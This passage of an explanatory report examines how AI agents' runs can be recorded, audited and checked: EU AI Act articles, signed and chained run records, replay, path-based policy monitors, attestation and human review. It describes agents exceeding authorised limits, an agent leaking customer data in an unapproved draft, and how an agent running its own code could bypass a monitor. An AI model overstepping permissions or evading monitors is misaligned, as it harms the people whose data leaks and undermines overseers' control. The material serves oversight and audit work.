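The high-risk rules do not go nearly that far. No official watches each use, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The fear has more basis in the new ban on intimate images, because lawmakers suggest that companies hosting image generators could comply by using abuse detection and reporting, which both involve looking at what customers do. But rules aimed at models can also lead to monitoring. Anthropic's filters on its Fable models examine users' messages and files because of what those models can do, whatever the customer's purpose. Whether users are monitored seems to depend more on how dangerous the ability is and who hosts the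 model than on whether a law names models or uses.

### A bad run within an approved use

Even a well-drawn category covers many runs that nobody examined when the provider approved the system. Paul and Nandy give a hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness and passes its assessment before launch. Three weeks later, the company updates the documents that the chatbot searches for its answers, and the share of answers with made-up information rises from 4% to 9%. The model's weights have not changed, and the chatbot still serves the purpose the company assessed.

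The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Paul and Nandy believe that a new document collection would not count. This is debatable, because the Act's definition depends on whether an unplanned change affects compliance, not on whether the weights change. The provider also has to manage risks throughout the system's life, and the deployer has to monitor the system. But a company that checks accuracy once a year could miss errors for months.

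The approval would not have protected every customer even if nothing had changed. A chatbot that meets the standard with a 4% error rate still gives false information in 40 of every 1,000 answers. The assessment is evidence of the system's overall performance, but a customer who receives one of those 40 answers needs someone to find that particular mistake, preferably before the bank acts on it.

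One part of the EU's high-risk rules regulates individual uses of AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use AI to search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation from a court or an equivalent authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. They must also document every use in the police file, and they may not take a decision that has harmful legal effects on someone based on the match alone.

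A judge who considers one search can ask about the suspect, the offence and whether the search is necessary, questions that a general approval of the software cannot settle. This safeguard is practical only when there are few enough searches for courts to handle. Courts could not review every answer from a loan chatbot that handles 10,000 questions a day.

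## What can the record of a single run prove?

A bank can record every answer its loan chatbot gives. If a customer disputes one, an investigator can examine just the run that produced it. A run record is stored evidence of a run's inputs, decisions and actions, and of the rules that applied to it. Its value as proof depends on what it contains, who wrote it and whether anyone could have changed it since.

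### What a run record should contain

In December 2025, users reported that the coding tool Antigravity had wiped a D: drive. The damage was obvious, but an investigator would have to reconstruct who had authorised which action, and on what basis, to explain it. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) starts from this incident and lists eight things an investigator may need to know about an agent's action. The table applies them to the email from the bank's June run and adds the effect of the action. The details in the table are invented.

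| Question | Entry for the June email |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted? | The report-writing agent |
| On whose authority? | A finance manager, who asked for the report and approved draft 3 |
| Which model and instructions were in use? | The exact model version, system prompt and list of tools |
| What data and tools did the agent touch? | A table of totals, one customer's file and the mail program |
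| Which rule applied? | Rule 12, version 7: no customer data outside the bank |
| What was the basis for the decision? | The filter found no customer data in draft 3 |
| What did the agent have permission to do, and what did it do? | It had permission to send draft 3 but sent draft 4 |
| What was the effect? | The email reached an outside auditor |
| How can someone check these entries? | The filter and the mail program signed their own records |

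### When a log exists but doesn't answer the question

Many systems already produce logs, but a log may not contain the answers. To test this, Solozobov built 64 artificial cases covering eight kinds of evidence, including records of an agent's reasoning, signed permissions, workflow diagrams and logs from a firewall that screens tool calls. For each kind, one case is complete and seven have a defect, such as a missing approval or policy, or two entries that name different people. Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence.

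A checker overclaims when it accepts evidence as sufficient even though something necessary is missing, incomplete or contradictory. One checker accepted any case that contained a trace, which is a log of the agent's steps. It accepted 56 cases, 48 of them wrongly, and so overclaimed in 75% of all cases. A checker that looked only for a correctly formatted record also overclaimed in 75%, and one that looked for a ledger entry or a signed permission overclaimed in 50%. Two stricter checkers never overclaimed. One required four types of document, and the other tested the validity of each kind of evidence separately.

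The 75% figure does not estimate how often real audits go wrong. The benchmark's construction rules determined the correct answers, and no human reviewer judged the cases. If Solozobov's program deleted the approval, the case was labeled as missing it. The figure is 75% because six of the eight versions keep a trace but lack something else. A larger share of complete cases would have produced a lower rate. The benchmark is still useful for demonstrating the mistake of checking that a file exists without checking whether it names the approver.

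Solozobov also tested a more detailed method from the same research project. It never overclaimed, but it classified only 56% of the individual items correctly. It did no better than the four-document checklist at deciding which cases were sufficient.

### How hashes, chains and signatures work

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it. Most proposals for run records protect them in three steps.

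The first step is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the record. A common method, SHA-256, turns text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. An auditor who has the original hash can recompute it from the stored file to see whether the file has changed, but not what changed. Both parties must hash exactly the same characters, so a protocol must specify details such as the order of the fields.

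The second step is to chain the records by putting the hash of each one into the next. Suppose someone edits record 5. Its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 6. To hide the edit, they have to rewrite record 6, which changes its hash too, and then do the same for every later record. Someone who controls the whole file can do this in seconds. But if an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, the final hash of the rewritten chain will not match it.

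The third step is a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may have. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the record's hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. The auditor still has to learn from a reliable source whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can sign records too.

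### AIREP's four records

A log entry that the system stopped an email could mean that a filter decided to stop it, that the filter sent an instruction, that the mail program carried out the instruction, or that someone checked and found that no email had arrived. AIREP, Abak's experimental protocol, has a separate record for each of these events. A decision record gives the input, the rule or other basis, and the verdict, such as release or block. A control record reports that someone sent or received the instruction, and identifies the action it authorised. An execution record contains a report from the program that was supposed to act on whether it carried out the action, failed or suppressed it. An effect record describes what someone observed afterwards. Each record must also state what it doesn't cover.

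Suppose the bank's filter checks draft 3 of the report, finds only totals and releases it. The agent then adds a customer's name to explain an odd figure and sends draft 4 to an outside auditor. The four records might look like this, with shortened, invented hashes.

| Record | Written by | Main contents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The bank's filter | Input: draft 3, hash 7c1e. Basis: rule 12, version 7. Verdict: release | Whether the mail program got the instruction |
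| Control | The mail program | Instruction 881 received. Authorised action: send draft 3 to the auditor, hash a93f | Whether the email went out |
| Execution | The mail program | Instruction 881 executed. Hash of the action carried out: d20b | Whether the email arrived |
| Effect | The auditor's mail server | Email received at 09:16. Observer: independent of the mail program | Whether the bank should have sent it |

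AIREP compares the hash of the authorised action with the hash of the executed one. Here the hashes differ, so the bank learns that the agent sent something other than what the filter had released. Someone still has to open the stored copies of both drafts to find the customer's name. If the hashes had matched, the bank would know only that the two reports matched. If the execution record were missing, AIREP would report missing evidence and would not count the comparison as passed.

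AIREP also grades how far an auditor can rely on each record's origin. A record in the lowest class, Core, has the right format and a hash that matches its contents, but anyone could have made it. A record in the Authenticated class also has a valid signature from an unrevoked key that the auditor already accepts as the producer's. For the Witnessed class, an independent party must have signed a recent statement of the chain's length and latest hash. An auditor can then tell if someone has cut off or rewritten the part of the chain that the witness saw.

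None of these classes guarantees that a report is true. If the mail program records that it sent an email when it did not, its signature will still be valid. Abak therefore treats a signature as evidence of who made a statement, and relies on other evidence to establish whether the statement is true. The effect record helps most when a different organisation writes it, because both parties would then have to make the same error or tell the same lie for a false report to match the record.

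AIREP is still experimental. The current version, a beta that Abak released on 9 September 2026, is neither an approved standard nor a certificate of legal compliance. An outside developer who wrote a program to produce records for an earlier version found that version's specification ambiguous about exactly what to sign. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, also an outsider, wrote a program to check records in the current version. It agreed with the expected result in 17 of 18 cases, and AIREP's maintainers blame the remaining case on an error in the expected results. Hillier had those results in advance, which makes the agreement less impressive. Nobody outside the project has yet tested a program that produces records together with one that checks them on the same version, and Abak has not measured AIREP's speed or storage needs.

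### Why a second record matters

Even if a bank signs and chains its agent's log perfectly, the log may be missing an email that the agent never recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an invented example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". So that an auditor can check this, they first restate it as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had prior approval from a signed-in person, and that the approval named the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor then compares three logs, kept by the agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

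For one email, all three logs agree, so the email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway's log shows that the email went out, but the server's log has no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email proves the firm's claim false. For a third email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the auditor cannot decide whether the email complied. Zhao and colleagues would report the loss as a fault in record-keeping rather than assume that the agent broke the rule.

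In the last situation, the agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, while the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor needs another record to find out which.

Zhao and colleagues generalize from this and give a short proof. One bad email refutes the claim, but to support it the auditor needs evidence that no email is missing, which the agent's own log cannot provide. They also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who deliberately left out or invented 28 log entries. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software revealed none of these, but a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

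The second record can come from several places. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service an agent contacts should sign a receipt for each request, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Figuera runs the project developing this system and admits that services currently have no reason to take part. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) instead puts the agent's login credentials in a separate component, which signs a record whenever the agent uses them. Editing a local file requires no login, so the agent's own software has to report the edit, and the record is labeled as coming from that software.

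### Which model answered?

A run record should name the model, but a company that rents one may not know which model it used. It may have asked for the "latest" version, and the provider can change which model that label refers to at any time. The provider may also switch to a different model when the first is busy. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a route receipt for each answer. The receipt can show the model requested and the model that answered, any switch to a backup, the use of web searches or files, and whether a safety filter intervened. If the provider withholds a detail, it has to note this on the receipt and give the reason.

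In Schmalbach's invented example, a company uses a tool to summarise contracts, and one summary leaves out an important exception to a customer's obligations. The company doesn't know whether to blame the model, the document search or a backup model. The receipt shows that the provider did not switch to a backup or cut the input short. It also shows that "latest" pointed to a model version from 18 April, while the company had tested the one from 2 March. Engineers can run the older version on the same passages and compare the results. The receipt does not prove that the new model caused the omission, but it leaves far fewer possibilities to check.

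In April 2026 Schmalbach examined the public documentation of eight AI platforms and serving tools. Several reported parts of this information, such as the model that a router had chosen, but none offered a complete receipt that a customer could take elsewhere. The proposed format requires the receipt to record whether the model's label was fixed or could be moved to another version, but the field for the model that actually answered is optional. The listed fields do not include a signature, so the customer has to trust the provider. Such receipts would clear up honest confusion over versions but would do little to expose a reseller that deliberately substitutes a cheaper model.

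### Records of a whole system or a research project

The cause of a bad run sometimes dates from months earlier. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an invented bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was live that day, what data it was trained on, what instructions it had, and who approved its release. This information is often scattered across software logs, settings files and emails.

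The proposed audit trail covers the system's whole life, from the choice of a model to training, testing, release and repairs. It includes human decisions as well as technical events. If a manager waives a safety check, for example, the trail records who waived it, why and for how long. All the events share identifiers, so an investigator can start with the customer's complaint and work back to the approval. A run record for the chatbot would therefore only need to identify the deployment, because the trail would contain the deployment's history.

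Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version that chains the entries with hashes. They acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not that one caused another. The bank would still have to interview staff and study the conversation to explain the bad advice.

In science, the corresponding proposal extends the "research object", a package that keeps a paper's data, software and methods together. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, would add a record of the AI's part in the work, containing the model and its settings, the prompts, the outputs and a trace of the author's edits. A one-page card would summarise the record for reviewers. If the text is confidential, authors could give reviewers only its hash and let a trusted auditor see redacted logs.

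Binkyte and colleagues demonstrated the idea by having a small Llama model organise notes on earlier research. They had read the papers and written the notes themselves, and they instructed the model in the prompt to use nothing else. A reviewer could learn far more about how the draft came about from the package than from a sentence saying that the authors used AI for editing.

The package would not reveal a chatbot that an author used in another window and did not report. Binkyte and colleagues concede that real use is often spread over many tools and hard to capture, and they have not yet tested whether the package helps reviewers. Journals that already struggle to get one sentence of disclosure from authors may struggle more to get a full package. The package is more promising for careful authors who want to show how they worked.

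### What the EU's logging duty requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk AI system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must cover events that help identify when the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

The article lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that use cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must at least be able to show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

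A loan-assessment tool that logs every score might therefore satisfy the article without recording which rule a loan officer applied or why the officer overruled the tool. The article does not mention hashes, signatures or a second log from an independent party. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging was in its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. Until these standards are in force, a provider that wants its logs to be convincing in a dispute must decide for itself what to include.

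### Why a second run may differ

Giving an agent the same task again may not settle a dispute about what happened, because even an unchanged agent can take a different path. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but the output of models on shared servers still varies. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) traces this to how computers round numbers. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order of the additions inside a model can depend on how many requests the server handles together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses.

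A small difference between two runs of an agent can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs at temperature zero whose text first differed at the 94th token. The agents then chose different first tools, and only one of them completed the task.

Another experiment, in *The Replay Gap* (2026), tested the agent and its environment separately. The researchers repeated 11,702 recorded actions in fresh copies of the original environment, and all but one returned the same result code. They then let the agents continue on their own and measured how far the new actions departed from the old ones, with 0 meaning no difference. When the same model restarted from an early point, the average difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.72 across six sets of runs. With a different model, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.95. A bank whose provider has since retired the original model could therefore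 learn little about the June run by repeating it with another model.

Ordinary software can also make a replay differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents, without making new model calls. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 matched. They also found four differences in the stored data that did not appear in the visible outputs.

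Playing back the original run is more reliable. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) saves every response from the model and its tools, then supplies the saved responses instead of calling the model again. In its strict mode, it compares the playback with the record and identifies the first event that differs. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the conditions for this to work. The task, code and starting state must be the same, and the software around the model must behave predictably, though the model itself need not. The record must contain every outside response that affected the run, and the playback must match each response to the right request.

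Playing back a recorded run shows what happened, but not what the model would have done with different instructions. To study that, researchers have to run the model many times and report how often each result occurs.

Most of the facts in a dispute over the bank's email can be checked even if the model would not write the same text twice. The records can show which customer file the agent opened, which draft the manager approved, which draft went out and who received it. If the filter applies fixed rules, the bank can also run draft 4 through it to see whether the filter would have caught the name. To do this, the bank needs the exact rules in force in June, which AIREP does not require it to keep. The receipts in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) include the policy's version number and hash, but the bank still has to store the policy itself.

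The records do not show why the model added the name. They also cannot show whether the manager read draft 3 carefully or approved it at a glance.

### If the harm has already happened

One objection is that a record comes too late to prevent harm. The auditor has already seen the customer's name, and a signed record can't undo that. For irreversible harms, such as a death or a large theft of data, a record is a poor substitute for a control that stops the action beforehand.

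But no control stops everything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) cites a computer security principle, set out by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, that systems which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Tallam works for a company in this field, but the principle is decades older than the field's products.

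A reliable record helps establish liability. In the bank's case, it shows that the manager approved a draft without the name, which suggests that the fault lay in the gap between the filter and the mail program rather than with the manager. The customer would have evidence for a complaint, as would a job applicant if a hiring tool recorded how it ranked each candidate. A court would still have to decide who was legally responsible.

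The bank can also use its records to find and correct other errors by searching for every run in which the email sent differed from the one authorised. It can then tell the affected customers and ask the recipients to delete the emails. Without the records, it might have to warn every customer or none.

Finally, developers can learn from a recorded failure. Anthropic needed a record of the original run to replay the Mythos 5 break-in, and the replays exposed a fault in the model's conduct. The bank would learn a simpler lesson, that the mail program should refuse any draft the filter has not checked.

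There is less evidence that keeping records makes organisations behave better. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to test whether having an audit trail changes behaviour. Any such benefit would depend on someone reading the records, and a bank that runs its agent a million times a year will read very few of them unless a program selects which to examine.

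## How can a run be checked before it takes effect?

To stop the June email, the bank needs a program between the agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a step, the program checks it against the bank's rules, then lets it run, holds it for a person to review or blocks it. Engineers have long used such programs, called reference monitors, to confine ordinary software.

Most permissions cover one action at a time, so they cannot stop a harmful sequence such as opening a customer's file and then emailing an outsider. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when an agent used more than one tool.

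### A rule that takes the path into account

Kaptein and colleagues write such a rule as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) = a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. P is the path so far, s\* is the agent's proposed next step, and Σ is the state of the organisation. The result is the probability that taking the step would break the rule. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can recompute the result.

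Σ covers facts that no single agent's path contains. Suppose one agent at a bank advises on a secret merger and another trades shares. If the advising agent reads the merger file and then asks the trading agent for help, both may stay within their own permissions, and the problem can be detected only with a shared record of who has read what.

When several rules apply to a step, the framework combines their results into one score:

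v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

The bank needs only two of the paper's sample rules. The leak rule applies when the agent proposes to send something outside. It divides the highest sensitivity rating among the data the agent has read by the maximum possible rating. The length rule gives a value that rises steadily with the number of completed steps, because a very long run may have gone wrong. In this invented example, the sensitivity scale runs from 0 to 5, summary totals rate 1, a customer file rates 4, and the limit is 20 steps.

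| Step proposed in June | Steps completed | Most sensitive data read | Leak rule | Length rule | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the totals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a draft | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Open a customer's file | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Revise the draft | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Email the report to the auditor | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 |

The last score is 1 − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.84. In March the agent read only the totals, wrote a draft and proposed the same email. The leak rule gave 0.2, the length rule gave 0.1, and the combined score was 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28. If the bank lets steps that score below 0.5 go ahead and sends those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a manager, the March email goes out and the June email waits for the manager.

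Ordinary access control is a special case of this function. It gives 0 if the type of action is on the agent's permitted list and 1 if it isn't, regardless of the path, the content of the action or the state of the organisation. The bank's agent is permitted to read, write and send, so access control would give 0 in every row of the table.

The leak rule is crude because it depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email contains. The June email would score 0.84 even if the agent had left out the customer's name. A manager's approval would not lower the score either, unless the bank wrote that into the rule.

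The combined score equals the chance of at least one breach only if breaches of different rules are independent. Twenty rules that each give a low score of 0.05 combine to 0.64, which would stop the step in this example. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that large sets of rules can block actions no single rule would block. They also say that nobody yet has enough labelled runs to turn the scores into true probabilities. They have not tested the framework. Kyvvu, the company linked to two of them, treats the scores in its own version as measures of severity.

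These checks work only if the agent can't bypass the monitor. An agent allowed to write and run its own code could contact a mail server directly instead of using the mail program the bank watches, so the bank would also have to confine that code.

### What a written instruction can do

The bank could also put its ban on emailing customer data in the system prompt. Kaptein and colleagues do not count a prompt as a rule, because it makes some steps less likely but cannot stop any of them.

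Many software teams rely on such instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a built-in control, but comparison with human labels suggested that only about a third of those matches were correct. A permission setting can block a particular command or file, but it can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what the agent is about to save.

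A clear instruction can still greatly change an agent's behaviour. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files. The original requests left out some limits, for instance that the agent should delete only the user's own files. Each agent made changes outside those limits in 13 to 54 of the tasks. When the researchers added a statement of the limits and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But nobody was trying to trick the agents, so this is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after reading a malicious web page.

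Longer instructions do not always improve a model's performance. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) added a procedure of about 5,200 characters, drawn from their own governance framework, to the start of simulated healthcare tasks. Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, completed 2 of 20 tasks with no added instructions, 1 with the procedure, and 4 with only a sentence telling it to confirm that each change had been saved. Its average partial credit was 0.43, 0.39 and 0.59, respectively.

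Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses some of a smaller model's limited capacity, leaving less for the task. The single sentence addressed models' common failure to check that a change had persisted before moving on. But with only 20 tasks, the difference between 2 and 4 successes could easily be chance.

The procedure had mixed results with stronger models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 completed 10 of 25 tasks that involved getting an insurer's approval for treatment, up from 6 without the procedure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 7 of 25. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on those tasks but did clearly worse on tasks where it acted for the insurer.

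One fault was the procedure's instruction to drive each case to its correct final status, which seemed to push one model to submit requests it should have held back. Giving the model permission to overrule the software's recommendation to submit did not help. When the researchers rewrote the instruction so that refusing, waiting and escalating also counted as finishing the job, the model's score on the task that had been hardest to fix rose from 0 to 1. A bank could create the same pressure by telling its agent to always deliver the report on time.

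The experiment tested only instructions, without a program that blocks actions or a person who approves them. It measured whether agents completed their tasks but not how often they broke rules.

### Programs that enforce rules on sequences

Google researchers have built a working engine for rules about paths. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to refund the person who sent money last week. The assistant could not make the refund without permission to send money, but a fixed permission would also let it pay a thief if it were hijacked.

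Sapien writes a new policy for each task, using a language model that reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but no emails, web pages or other outside material that could contain an attacker's instructions. For the refund, the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's list. Ordinary software tracks the agent's progress and refuses any call that does not fit the policy. The agent receives the refusal and can try another way without involving the user.

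Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models, and the agents' success rates were within a few percentage points of unrestricted agents' rates. To test security, they assumed the worst case, an attacker who controls every call the agent makes, and checked whether the policy would allow any sequence of calls that completed the attack. The policy ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test, and 62 to 85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. In Toolathlon, it ruled out about twice as many attacks as a plain list of permitted tools did.

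These results support the argument that order matters, but up to 38% of the attacks on long tasks remain possible. Sapien also relies on the user's request being sound. A vague request produces a loose policy. For example, if the bank's manager asks the agent to send the auditor "everything relevant", the policy may allow it to send a customer's file.

Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft use a blunter method. Every tool gets a label for the most sensitive data it handles, from public to restricted. Before a session starts, a program combines the labels and limits of all the tools the agent may use and keeps the strictest. It refuses any set of tools that combines access to confidential data with a way to send data outside. During the session, a second check tracks the data the agent actually accesses.

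The combination has to cover the whole set of tools, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

This method would stop the June leak, but it would also stop the harmless March report, because the agent has both the customer database and an outside mailbox. The bank would have to split the work between two agents or give the report-writer only totals. In a test catalogue with 16 policies, the default mode blocked 79.2% of all policy pairs, and a looser mode blocked 42.5%. Those figures suggest that broad labels can rule out many useful combinations, though they don't measure how often real work needs a blocked pair.

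### A test with a perfect score and a tie

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) adds a requirement for evidence. Its program allows an action, denies it or sends it to human review. A prohibition overrides everything else, and an action that matches no rule goes to review. If a rule requires an approved change ticket, the agent must supply a valid one, and no number of other documents can replace it.

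The main test used 60,000 artificial cases in 30 batches, from fields such as finance and healthcare. Some included forged signatures or outdated evidence. VeriWeave gave the expected answer in 98.9% of cases and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. Access control based on the user's role did so in 58.6% of cases and wrongly allowed many actions. When the researchers switched off VeriWeave's evidence check, the rate of wrongful approvals rose from zero to 28.7%.

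The artificial cases favour VeriWeave because the answer key is based on the same ideas about evidence and review that the program enforces. The test can show that the software does what its designers intended and that the evidence check affects the result, but not that the designers chose the right rules.

A smaller but more informative test used 150 constructed scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged the scenarios separately, without seeing the programs' answers, and agreed on every one. VeriWeave matched their answers in 80% of cases, the same rate as OPA and Cedar, two established programs for evaluating access rules. Its only errors were sending to review 30 of the 80 requests that both people considered safe to allow. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the human answers in 97.3% of cases.

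None of these four allowed anything that the two people would have stopped. But only 70 scenarios called for a stop, so a true error rate of about 4% could still have produced no errors. The language model's advantage came mostly from approving more of the harmless requests. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still prefer fixed rules for the final decision, because anyone can then repeat and audit it. They want better rules to reduce unnecessary reviews.

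### When a model checks another model

Coding products already use language models to decide which actions to allow. Besides rerunning the tasks, Yang and colleagues studied these checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In the original runs, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of the actions that fell outside the permitted limits. The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions, with and without a statement of the limits.

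| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, limits unstated | Limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits unstated | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Most of the errors came from missing rules. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned, and a checker cannot reliably enforce a rule it has not been given. Stronger models from the same companies did not solve the problem. With a stronger model, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 out of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to make the detailed judgements and the product treats a refusal as a block.

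Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one set of tests, Codex's checker rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A bank that wants a firm rule about customer data would need to stop its checker from approving poorly authorised actions on those grounds.

The test was hard because its tasks came from a benchmark designed to leave the limits unclear. The added statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but a manager who writes limits for a real task will probably forget some.

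### Signed evidence that an action is justified

A monitor with access only to tool calls cannot verify that a doctor's licence is valid or that a customer has closed an account. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that independent parties confirm such facts before a consequential action. This applies attestation to actions, using the kind of signature that protects run records.

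The agent cannot carry out the action itself. It first sends a request describing the action to a central program, the hub, which gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence required. The agent then collects a signed statement from each responsible source. Every statement includes the request number and an expiry time, so the agent cannot use it for another request or after it expires. The hub verifies the signatures, checks that nothing is missing or out of date, and applies a fixed rule. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub performs the action or issues a narrow permission for it. Otherwise it refuses the request.

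In one example, before an agent can deploy new software, the testing system must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system must confirm two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner must report no critical or high-severity weaknesses. In another, before an agent can prescribe a controlled drug, separate sources must confirm that the patient's other medicines do not conflict with it and that the prescriber's licence is valid.

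Banks handle large payments in much the same way. One employee enters the payment, another approves it under a separate login, and the account system confirms that the account holds enough money. The bank does not need to know what the first employee was thinking. Salfeld-Nebgen traces the idea to the separation of duties that the computer scientists David Clark and David Wilson formalised in 1987.

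For the June email, the bank could require its filter to sign a statement that a particular draft contains no customer data, its staff directory to confirm that the recipient is the appointed auditor, and the manager to approve the same draft. When the agent tried to send draft 4, the hub would refuse because it had statements only about draft 3.

Attestation and a rule about the path miss different problems. If the filter missed the customer's name in draft 4, every signature would still be valid and the email would go out. The leak rule would still give a high score, because the agent had opened the customer's file, but it cannot verify that the recipient is the auditor.

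Employees who approve a payment can also notice something odd that the form does not cover, such as a colleague who seems to be under pressure, while an automatic source checks only what it was set up to check. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a compromised source can sign a false statement, that facts can change between the check and the action, and that an agent could divide a harmful plan into steps that each have proper evidence. Collecting several signatures also takes too much time and engineering for routine actions, so someone has to decide which actions warrant it. So far the proposal has only a proof-of-concept program and no measurements of how well it works.

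### What EU law expects of human overseers

Human approval is the most familiar check before an action. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act sets a broader requirement, that providers design high-risk systems so people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Like the Act's other high-risk requirements, this one does not apply yet.

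The article does not require a person to approve each output. Its closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum uses.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act focuses on the provider and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a warning in the manual will not help a reviewer much if the deployer allows only ten seconds per case.

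How closely people should watch an agent is debatable. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Remy Wehrung argues that regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Wehrung would first ask why the agent received its combination of permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for checking agents' actions, replies that banks do score every card or account transaction automatically and send a small share to people for review. Both descriptions of banking are fair. It makes sense to score the actions of the bank's agent automatically too, but the bank should still ask whether an agent that writes reports needs customer files.

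### How well people review what agents propose

The largest direct test comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

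People also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The checker's rejection rate did not change with session length.

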